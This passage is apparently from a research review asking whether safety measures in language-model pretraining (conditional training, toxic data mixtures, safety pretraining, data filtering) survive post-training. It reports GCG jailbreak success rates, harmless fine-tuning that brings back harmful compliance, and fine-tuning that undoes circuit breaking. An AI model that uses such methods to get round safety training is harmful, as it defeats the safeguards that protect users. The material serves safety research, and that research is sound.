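The team then asked whether a developer could get the same result by pretraining normally and adding the feedback afterward. They took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and used the feedback objectives for the rest of the run, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. The data and their order stayed the same. Neither schedule matched conditional training from the start on any of the three tasks, though the gap was clearest for toxicity and personal information. The paper gives these scores for personal information:

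| Use of feedback | Tokens without feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 2.97 billion | 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

The last score is about 1.8 times the first, a smaller advantage than the "two to three times" in the paper's text. The difference looked larger under adversarial prompts, where the fine-tuned model leaked as much personal information after one round as the model with early feedback did after ten.

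This comparison varies both the timing and the amount of feedback. The model that got feedback from the start got twice as much as one of the models that got it late and ten times as much as the other. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the amount of feedback. The late models were also at a disadvantage because conditional fine-tuning adds two tags that were absent from their earlier training. Performance dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, nearly a third of the shorter run.

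The experiment doesn't show that early feedback beats the methods developers actually use to build assistants. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned on the same web text as before, now with scores attached, whereas the instruction-tuning studies they cite used examples written or selected to teach a task. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The comparison favored late feedback in one respect, since even the shorter schedule used 10% of the token budget for fine-tuning, compared with under 2% in the cited studies.

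### The reverse test

In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a good base model stays good. They trained a model conditionally for 1.6 billion tokens, then switched to the ordinary objective, and compared it with a model trained on the two objectives in the opposite order. Both models received the same amount of feedback, so the comparison separates the effect of the feedback's timing from the effect of its quantity.

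The paper reports the outcome only as a plot of the toxicity score over training. It gives no table of values, does not estimate how fast the advantage erodes, and does not discuss the curve in the text. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, includes the same experiments and reprints the plot without adding numerical values. The test covers one task and one switching point. The caption also does not specify whether the switched model still starts each sample with the "good" tag. This matters because a model could continue to behave well after the tag but behave badly without it.

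Even a precise rate of erosion would be hard to apply to assistants. In the reverse test, the second stage is half of all training and consists of raw web text, including the toxic passages that the tags had marked off. Post-training is normally far shorter, and its examples rarely demonstrate abuse. An advantage that disappeared after 1.6 billion tokens of web text might therefore still last through a few million polite conversations. It would be encouraging if the advantage survived the web text, but the conversations might still remove it by making the standard model equally polite.

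### A test of ability with the right design

A test of prediction applies the same pipeline *P* to different base models. The comparison of early and late feedback instead gives only the standard model an extra stage, to see whether it catches up with a conditional model. This helps a developer decide when to use feedback, but it is little help in predicting how two finished base models will behave after the same post-training pipeline.

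Korbak and colleagues ran an experiment with the right design, but used it to measure ability rather than safety. They fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether one sentence implies another. They used the same settings for every model within a task and repeated each run three times.

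Among the toxicity models, standard pretraining averaged 72.1 on GLUE and conditional training 71.4, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Reward-weighted regression averaged 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. The personal-information models all scored between 70.1 and 72.9. Conditional training thus had little effect on these models' GLUE scores, although the conditional model scored lower than the standard one on a test of writing working Python functions.

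None of this bears on safety, because the fine-tuned models could not generate text. For GLUE, the team had replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label or a rating. With a small change, they could have tested predictive validity by fine-tuning all six toxicity models on the same set of ordinary conversations and scoring their replies. Six models make 15 pairs, enough for a rough estimate of rank agreement. Sam and colleagues later followed pretraining interventions through instruction tuning in larger models.

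### Reasons to expect a difference to last

Without that experiment, the case for persistence rests on two arguments. A blog post that shares its title with the paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) proposes a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior. If this is right, a toxic base model should remain harder to fix, and its score should help predict the assistant's behavior. The post acknowledges that strong evidence is lacking. Earlier research had found that language models are robust to forgetting their training data, and larger ones more so, but it isn't clear that this holds when training actively rewards forgetting. Conditional training is also an odd test of the hypothesis, because the conditional model still learns the bad behavior and only associates it with a different tag.

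The other argument is mathematical. Korbak treats alignment as Bayesian updating, in which a base model supplies the prior and each round of feedback updates it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting model has a known ideal solution:

*π**(*x*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the probability the starting model gives a text *x*, *r*(*x*) is the text's reward, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting model's probabilities remain in the formula as a factor, so training adjusts them according to the reward rather than replacing them.

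The formula predicts how training changes the gap between two models. Suppose that they write toxic text 1.41% and 0.11% of the time (the two toxicity scores, treated as if they were rates), and that all harmless texts earn the same reward, which is higher than the single reward for all toxic texts. The same training then divides the odds of toxic text by the same number for both models. If that number is 10, the rates fall to about 0.14% and 0.01%. The worse model still writes toxic text about 13 times as often, so the base scores predict both the order and the ratio. But the gap in percentage points is only a tenth of what it was, and a test with a few hundred prompts would probably find no difference.

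This result may not hold in real pipelines. Korbak distinguishes the ideal solution from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave like it. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, so *π*<sub>0</sub> is the fine-tuned model and may already have lost much of what distinguished its base. Rewards also vary among toxic texts, so two models that write different kinds of toxic text would not improve by the same factor. The blog post suggests that conditional pretraining could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning an assistant needs, which would follow if the advantage of the better starting point persisted through post-training. The team did not test this and, when a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, replied that they weren't sure.

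## Toxic pretraining data and detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic forum posts to the pretraining data of a small language model. The posts made the base model more toxic, but after detoxification it was less toxic than a model pretrained without them. The Fresh Start Hypothesis implies the opposite, that a more toxic base model should become a more toxic assistant.

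### The mixtures and the tests

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B models, small predecessors of Olmo 3 with about a billion parameters, on six mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. The mixtures contained 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% 4chan text. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the mixtures grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the 4chan share rose. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture. They included the 25% share, which they call exaggerated, to make sure they captured the point at which more toxic text stops helping.

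For the toxicity tests, each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. Toxigen contains harmless passages and hostile ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished text that tends to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. The prompts and the classifier stayed the same before and after detoxification, so a mismatch between tests can't explain a change in the models' ranking, as it could in many of the bias studies.

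The base model trained only on C4 scored 41.40 on Toxigen and 31.15 on Real Toxicity Prompts. With 10% 4chan text, the scores were 49.50 and 46.08. General ability barely changed, with every mixture averaging 0.51 or 0.52 across eight standard tests.

### Steering and prompting

Li and colleagues count four detoxification methods as post-training, but two of them, steering and prompting, leave the model's weights unchanged, so results from those two show how easily someone can control a base model rather than how further training changes it.

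The steering method, inference-time intervention, acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Olmo-1B has 384 of them. The method has four steps:

1. Run toxic and harmless passages through the model and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Fit a linear classifier to each head's outputs, and keep the 30 heads that best separate toxic from harmless passages.
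3. In each of those heads, find the direction that leads from toxic to harmless.
4. While the model writes, shift the outputs of the 30 heads in that direction. The team used shifts of three sizes: weak, medium and strong.

Prompting only adds an instruction to keep the output respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content.

Each cell in the table gives the clean model's result on the left and the 10% model's on the right. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so the rise in loss shows how much a method damages the model.

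| Method | Toxigen (0% / 10%) | Real Toxicity Prompts (0% / 10%) | Loss (0% / 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

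The order of the two models reverses with every method. However, medium and strong steering damage the 10% model more than the clean one, which offsets part of its advantage under steering, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. The closest match is between the 10% model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). In this comparison, the 10% model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

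Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose again with larger shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, the 7.5-point difference between the two steered models is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. They did not report this test for models that had gone through SFT or DPO.

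### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

SFT and DPO change the weights, so they directly test whether a base score predicts behavior after post-training. The team used general instruction data for SFT, including material on web topics and code. It used UltraFeedback, a general collection of answers rated by an AI model, for DPO. Neither stage focused on toxicity.

The paper gives exact base scores only for the 0% and 10% mixtures, but a plot shows the base model's Toxigen score rising with the 4chan share up to 20%.

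| 4chan share | Toxigen: base | After SFT | After DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts: base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.40 | 39.27 | 38.86 | 31.15 | 28.00 | 29.67 |
| 5% | – | 38.40 | 33.91 | – | 26.21 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 49.50 | 37.62 | 27.45 | 46.08 | 25.78 | 13.02 |
| 15% | – | 37.45 | 26.88 | – | 25.81 | 13.19 |
| 20% | – | 38.20 | 29.34 | – | 26.39 | 15.97 |

After SFT, all five models scored within about two points of each other on both benchmarks. A small gap in the opposite direction had replaced the base models' gaps of 8 and 15 points. This reversal is uncertain because the paper gives no margin of error, although both benchmarks follow the same curve. The reversal after DPO is far too large to attribute to error in the scores.

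The benefit peaked at 15% 4chan text on Toxigen and at 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts, for both SFT and DPO. Above those shares, the final model became more toxic, but even at 20% it was less toxic than the model pretrained on clean data. These results therefore don't show at what share toxic data would become harmful overall.

DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity scores by 2.5 points on Toxigen and 1.5 on Real Toxicity Prompts, and the 10% model's by 22 and 33 points. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's formula, in which the same training divides the odds of toxic text by the same number for every starting model. If we treat the Real Toxicity Prompts scores as rates, DPO divided the odds by about 1.07 for the clean model and 5.7 for the 10% model. However, the formula's prediction assumes that the reward depends only on toxicity, and UltraFeedback's ratings cover much else. Li and colleagues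 attribute the difference to a clearer internal representation of toxicity in the models trained on 4chan.

The clean model's poor response may also depend on the preference data. DPO worked much better in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which applied it to models of similar size trained on ordinary web text, using pairs chosen specifically to discourage toxicity. With such pairs, the clean Olmo model might have caught up.

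### Choosing between two base models

Suppose a developer has the 0% and 10% models and plans to apply DPO. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the clean model scores 31.15 and the other 46.08. If the developer assumes that the less toxic base makes the less toxic assistant, the clean model is the obvious choice. After DPO, it scores 29.67, more than twice the 13.02 of the rejected model. Gap retention is

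(29.67 − 13.02) / (31.15 − 46.08) = −1.12

With DPO, the order reversed, and the new gap is slightly larger than the old one. With SFT instead, gap retention is −0.15, and the wrong choice worsens the result by only about two points. The base scores are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to predict how much the wrong choice will worsen the result.

Reversing the rule and choosing the most toxic base would not work either. Of the ten pairs among the five mixtures in the table, eight swap their order on Toxigen after SFT, and the same eight swap after DPO, so Kendall's tau is −0.6 in both cases. The other two pairs compare the 20% model with the 10% and 15% models, and in both the more toxic base stays more toxic. A developer who chose the base with the highest score would pick the 20% model, which scores 29.34 after DPO, while the 15% model scores 26.88.

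To use the base score, a developer would have to know where the curve turns. Li and colleagues advise practitioners to find the best share of toxic data by experiment, which means running the post-training that the developer hoped to avoid by using the base score.

### How far the reversal generalizes

These models were weak, scoring between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. They also remained fairly toxic after SFT. A modern pipeline with dedicated safety data might reduce toxicity to near zero in all of them, a floor effect that would hide differences between them.

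4chan is also an unusual source, and its posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity. The toxic mixtures also contained more text overall. Li and colleagues checked that MMLU scores stayed stable when they compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but the paper reports no such check for toxicity after DPO. A mixture with the same amount of harmless forum posts would help show whether the toxicity itself made the difference. A developer who loosens a web filter would also let in milder and more varied material than 4chan, and the experiment doesn't show that this would have the same effect.

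Later work has had mixed results. *IF-GUIDE* applied DPO to pairs of base models in four small architectures with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. One model in each pair had ordinary pretraining. For the other, the researchers identified the 2% of training tokens that most encouraged toxic output and penalized the model for predicting them. They then scored 25 continuations of each prompt for toxicity from 0 to 1 and averaged the highest score for each prompt.

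On Real Toxicity Prompts, the less toxic base model stayed less toxic after DPO in all four pairs, and 59% to 76% of the original gap remained. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, for example, scored 0.585 and 0.118 before DPO and 0.437 and 0.097 after it. On BOLD, a test of bias toward demographic groups, the order narrowly reversed for the two smallest pairs. The smallest pair's scores went from 0.276 and 0.114 to 0.094 and 0.106.

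This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the less toxic model in each pair had still trained on toxic text. The penalty taught it to avoid that text, much as unlikelihood training did in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. *IF-GUIDE* also includes models pretrained on data without the toxic documents, but these did not go through DPO. Applying DPO to them would have tested the reversal much more directly.

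Image generators also kept their safety ranking after further training. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained versions of the same text-to-image model on data with 0 to 9.6% unsafe images, nearly the range over which Li and colleagues found that the benefit of steering grew. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% for the cleanest model to 26.4% for the most contaminated one. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection of attractive, entirely safe pictures. All of the models became less safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose most for the cleanest model, to 25.3%, which narrowed the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

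That fine-tuning was meant to improve how the images look and included no examples of refusing or avoiding an unsafe request. The result therefore shows that a difference between base models can persist through training unrelated to safety, but it doesn't test whether exposure to unsafe images makes safety training more effective.

Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data can make a model easier to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, removed it from the pretraining data of models with 1.8 billion parameters, and then trained them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. When the filter removed individual medical tokens, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. When the filter removed whole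 documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The study argues that its result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues. After token filtering, a model can learn to refuse by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic remarks consist largely of words that also appear in harmless training text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between propensities and knowledge. They filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to restore the filtered knowledge. They speculate that including bad data in training can help only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require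 precise knowledge. By contrast, if a model never learned facts that appear in only a few training documents, an attacker has nothing to restore.

Differences in propensity between base models can also shrink after post-training instead of reversing. When Tice and colleagues filtered discussions of AI out of the pretraining data, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models mostly disappeared after post-training.

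## Safety pretraining measured at three stages

A safety gap between models that disappears after post-training can return with further training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Safety Pretraining*, where they tested models before instruction tuning, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics. Sam and colleagues then used the same three tests to study when in pretraining safety interventions should begin.

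### What safety pretraining changes

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using a language model and a smaller classifier and keeping the higher of the two scores so that little harmful text would slip through. The treatment of a text then depended on its score:

- Text that scored 0 stayed as it was.
- For scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text to explain the harm. It turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened.
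- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with a reason. The team also rewrote these dialogues as articles on ethics, which it called moral education.

The rewriting alone produced more than 100 billion tokens. This is much more than filtering, because the base model practices refusing long before post-training.

In some models, the team also inserted a special token at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length. This harmfulness tag resembles the "bad" tag of Korbak and colleagues, but here a decoding method called SafeBeam uses it to filter continuations as the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It discards the half with the highest probability of the tag, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

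Every model then went through SFT on general conversations and two safety datasets. Maini and colleagues included the safety data to make the standard model a strong baseline. Tagged models were also trained on some tagged examples at this stage, so their post-training differed slightly.

### The gap closes and reopens

The table gives attack success rates in percent. As in Sam and colleagues' study, the base models were given harmful texts to continue, while the later models were given harmful requests.

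| Pretraining and decoding | Base | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary sampling | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Safety, ordinary sampling | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Safety, SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Under ordinary sampling, the gap between standard and safety pretraining was 15.3 points in the base models, 0.9 after instruction tuning and 15.8 after mathematics training. Gap retention was therefore 0.06 at the second stage and 1.03 at the third.

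The middle column shows a floor effect. On a test of 1,000 requests, rates of 1.6% and 0.7% would mean 16 failures against 7, which is close to the smallest difference such a test can detect. The relative gap persisted at all three stages. The standard model's rate was 1.5 times the other's in the base models, 2.3 times after instruction tuning, and 1.7 times after training on GSM8K.

The base scores were close to the scores after harmless fine-tuning, which were 3 to 6 points lower in each row. The assistant's score before that fine-tuning was a poor guide, since an assistant that complied with 1.6% of harmful requests went on to comply with 38.8%. The base score would have been the better warning for a developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model. But this comparison covers only two kinds of pretraining, and the first and last columns come from different tests, so the closeness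 of the levels may be partly luck.

Safety pretraining reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not prevent it. Maini and colleagues call the increase in the safety-pretrained models marginal, but under ordinary sampling the rate rose by 22 points, compared with 37 for the standard model. Safety pretraining with ordinary sampling accounts for about half of their headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, and the rest depends on the tags and SafeBeam. Their statement that the standard base model's rate is four times that of the safety-pretrained one also uses the SafeBeam score.

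### Why removing harmful text was not enough

Maini and colleagues also added the measures one at a time and tested each model after the GSM8K fine-tuning. The model trained on unaltered data complied with 38.8% of requests. Training only on text that scored 0 raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text lowered it to 33.6%, then adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and finally adding the moral education lowered it to 23.0%.

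They suggest that a model not trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for 4chan text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data with no toxic or harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the ordinary one, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

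Maini and colleagues report only the safe-only model's final rate, not its score before post-training, so we can't tell from their comparison whether testing the base model would have exposed the problem. Sam and colleagues tested a safe-only model at all three stages.

### Changing when the interventions start

Sam and colleagues trained four kinds of model, again with 1.7 billion parameters and on 600 billion tokens each. One had the interventions from the start. Two began with only safe text and switched to the intervention data, one after 20% of the tokens and the other after 60%. The fourth used only safe text throughout. The team ran the experiment with and without the harmfulness tags. They then gave the models the same kind of instruction tuning, followed by one pass through GSM8K.

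The paper plots attack success rates without giving the numbers, but its text and captions give most of the ranking under ordinary sampling. In the table, 1 is the safest, and a range such as 1–2 means the paper doesn't rank the two models against each other.

| Interventions start after | Tokens in the intervention phase | Base | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 3 | 3–4 | 2 |
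| 20% | 480 billion | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 60% | 240 billion | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Never (safe text only) | 0 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

The base test predicted safety fairly well at first. The two models with a delayed start were the safest both before and after instruction tuning. The safe-only model was the least safe base model, so its base score would have counted against it.

Fine-tuning on mathematics then changed the order. The model that started at 20% was now the safest, and the one that started at 0% had become safer than the one that started at 60%. The table follows the paper's caption and conclusion, which favor a start at 0% or 20%. The abstract is less clear, because it recommends 20% to 60% and says the benefit is clearest after fine-tuning.

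On this reading, four of the six pairs of models have a known order both in the base models and after GSM8K. Three of those pairs kept their order and one reversed. Kendall's tau is between 0 and 0.67, depending on the order of the other two pairs. A developer who trusted the base test would have rejected the safe-only model and then had to choose between the 20% and 60% models, which turned out to be the safest and one of the two least safe, respectively.

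The decoding method affected the results as much as the stage did. With SafeBeam, the model trained with the interventions from the start was the safest at all three stages, although it was only the third safest base model under ordinary sampling. This is probably because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harmful text, and this model had been trained with the tags the longest. Starting the interventions earlier also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activations.

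The ranking changed again when Sam and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, the automated attack that Li and colleagues had also tried. Under this attack, SafeBeam worked best on the models that had started at 20% or 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to the attack's success. Choosing a model by its base score can therefore lead to the right choice for one way of running it and the wrong choice for another, even when post-training is identical.

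### Timing, amount and chance

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that start the intervention earlier also see more intervention data. The same problem made Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late feedback hard to interpret. The amount of data can't explain why the base models that started at 20% and 60% were safer than the one that started at 0%, since they saw less of it. It could explain why the 60% model, which saw the least, fell behind after training on GSM8K.

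The results may also depend on the particular training runs. Sam and colleagues averaged their attack success rates under ordinary sampling over five samples of each model's answers, which accounts for chance variation in sampling but not in pretraining. Each pretraining run took 32 processors six or seven days, and they report no repeated runs for these scores. If two runs on identical data can differ by as much as the 20% and 60% models did, part of the ranking is due to chance.

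A comparison by Maini and colleagues has a similar difficulty. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a standard base model that was trained on harmfulness tags only during instruction tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for a model trained on the tags from the start of pretraining. But the 8% matches the rate for their full safety model, which was also trained on rewritten text and refusals, so the two models probably differ in more than the timing of the tags.

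### Why harmless fine-tuning might bring the difference back

GSM8K contains no harmful requests, so the standard model can't have learned from it to comply with them. It must have been able to comply already, and instruction tuning had suppressed the behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. This would explain why the suppression is weak.

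Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. The more probable a model finds a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so training a model on a dataset amounts to learning to compress that dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a large one (*D*<sub>1</sub>, the pretraining data), a small one (*D*<sub>2</sub>, the alignment data) and a much smaller newcomer (*D*<sub>3</sub>, the later fine-tuning data). As the newcomer grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two, at rates related by

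d*γ*<sub>2</sub>/d*l* = Θ(*k* × d*γ*<sub>1</sub>/d*l*)

Here *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> are the normalized compression rates for the first two datasets (lower is better), and *l* and *k* are the sizes of *D*<sub>3</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub>, each divided by the size of *D*<sub>2</sub>. Θ means the relation holds up to a constant factor. With 600 billion tokens of pretraining data and, say, 300 million of alignment data, *k* is 2,000, so a little new data would damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 2,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

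If this is right, two assistants that look alike after instruction tuning should drift back toward their base models, and the differences between those base models should return. The gap between Maini and colleagues' models was 15.3, 0.9 and 15.8 points at the three stages, which fits this prediction closely.

However, the theorem describes an idealized compressor. It assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few kinds of text are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this second assumption the main weakness of their theory. The theorem also concerns how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to how often it complies with harmful requests.

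In the first of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved each model at three points during SFT, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some margins were large (0.1589 against 0.2018) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

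In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe training. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. This is weaker evidence for the GSM8K results than it may seem, because unsafe answers teach unsafe behavior directly and the experiment did not test harmless data. Ji and colleagues say cost kept them from checking elasticity systematically across pretraining and alignment.

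A simpler explanation for the GSM8K results is that the training may only make the model less likely to refuse, since every GSM8K example answers the question. Sam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response. If a model stops opening with a refusal, what it writes next depends on its pretraining, and the old difference reappears even if the model hasn't generally moved back toward its base. Measuring whether the fine-tuned model's predictions on ordinary web text also move back toward the base model's would help separate the two explanations.

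Sam and colleagues' ranking is harder to reconcile with elasticity, since models that returned to their base behavior should also return to their base order, and the 60% model changed rank. The theory might still explain this, because it predicts that the larger dataset has more influence. The 60% model was trained on 360 billion tokens of safe text without interventions and 240 billion in the intervention phase, so further training could pull it back toward the earlier data. But the same reasoning predicts that the 0% model would be safer than the 20% model, and the 20% model was safer.

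### Missing knowledge stays missing

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports a gap between filtered and unfiltered models that lasted through further training, because the filtering removed hazardous knowledge instead of changing a disposition. The test used multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to biological threats, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.55% right and a filtered one 33.87%, where guessing gives 25%. After another 36 million tokens of practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the scores were 45.62% and 35.83%, so the gap went from 9.7 to 9.8 points. Long fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Elasticity would predict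 that the filtered models stay ignorant, since their base model lacked the knowledge too. They could still answer correctly when the prompt included a passage with the facts, so a low score on this test doesn't predict what a model will do with a search tool. None of these models went through full assistant post-training, so the size of the gap in a finished chat model is unknown.

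## Linear separability of harmful concepts as a predictor

Toxicity scores and attack success rates measure what a base model writes, and in several of the experiments so far, the base model with the better score behaved worse after post-training. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representation of toxicity is a better predictor. They think their 4chan models improved so much after DPO because those models represented toxicity more clearly. If they are right, a developer could estimate a base model's alignability (how much a given amount of post-training or steering improves its behavior) by measuring how distinctly it represents harm.

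### How a linear probe works

The usual measuring tool is a linear probe. As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for a set of texts already labeled harmful or harmless, then fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. For activations *x*, the probe's score is

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

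where *w* holds one weight for each activation and *b* is a fixed offset. A text with a score above zero counts as harmful. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the weights are (2, −1) and the offset is −0.5, a text with activations (1, 0.3) scores 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2.

Suppose a probe gives three harmful texts scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and three harmless ones scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −1.0. With a cutoff at zero, it classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 83%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful text has the higher score, here eight of nine, or 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so if every score rose by 2, accuracy would fall to 50% but the AUC would stay at 0.89.

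A high AUC doesn't prove that a model represents harm itself, because harmful and harmless texts tend to use different words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using harmful and harmless prompts that both contained alarming words, such as the harmless "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the words. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Comparing two base models on the same texts removes part of this problem, though the model with the higher score may just represent alarming words better.

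### The superposition argument

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions has to let their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*<sub>i</sub> = max |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>| over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* has length one, so entanglement is 0 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and 1 for a direction that coincides with another. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they are evenly spread, their lines are 60° apart and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are 20° apart and the third is 80° from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

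The hypothesis is that the direction for a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps heavily with the directions for other concepts, and that more examples reduce this overlap. Toxicity would be rare in a filtered corpus like C4. Overlap matters for detoxification because steering the activations away from the toxic direction also shifts them along any overlapping concept. A shift of 5 units moves them 4.7 units along a concept with an overlap of 0.94, but only 0.9 units along one with an overlap of 0.17. Less overlap should therefore allow a developer to suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else.

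To test the link with frequency, Li and colleagues trained a toy transformer whose internal state had only four dimensions. Its data came from three random processes, each producing four distinct sequences, for a total of 12 features. They varied how much rarer one process was than the others and trained the model ten times on each dataset. They calculated that 12 features in four dimensions have an average entanglement of at least 0.43. The features of the common processes averaged about 0.8. Those of the rare process were more entangled, but as their share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward that of the common features.

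The toy model has no equivalent of harm, and Li and colleagues did not try to suppress any of its features. Their results support the claim about frequency, but they do not show whether a cleaner direction is easier to suppress.

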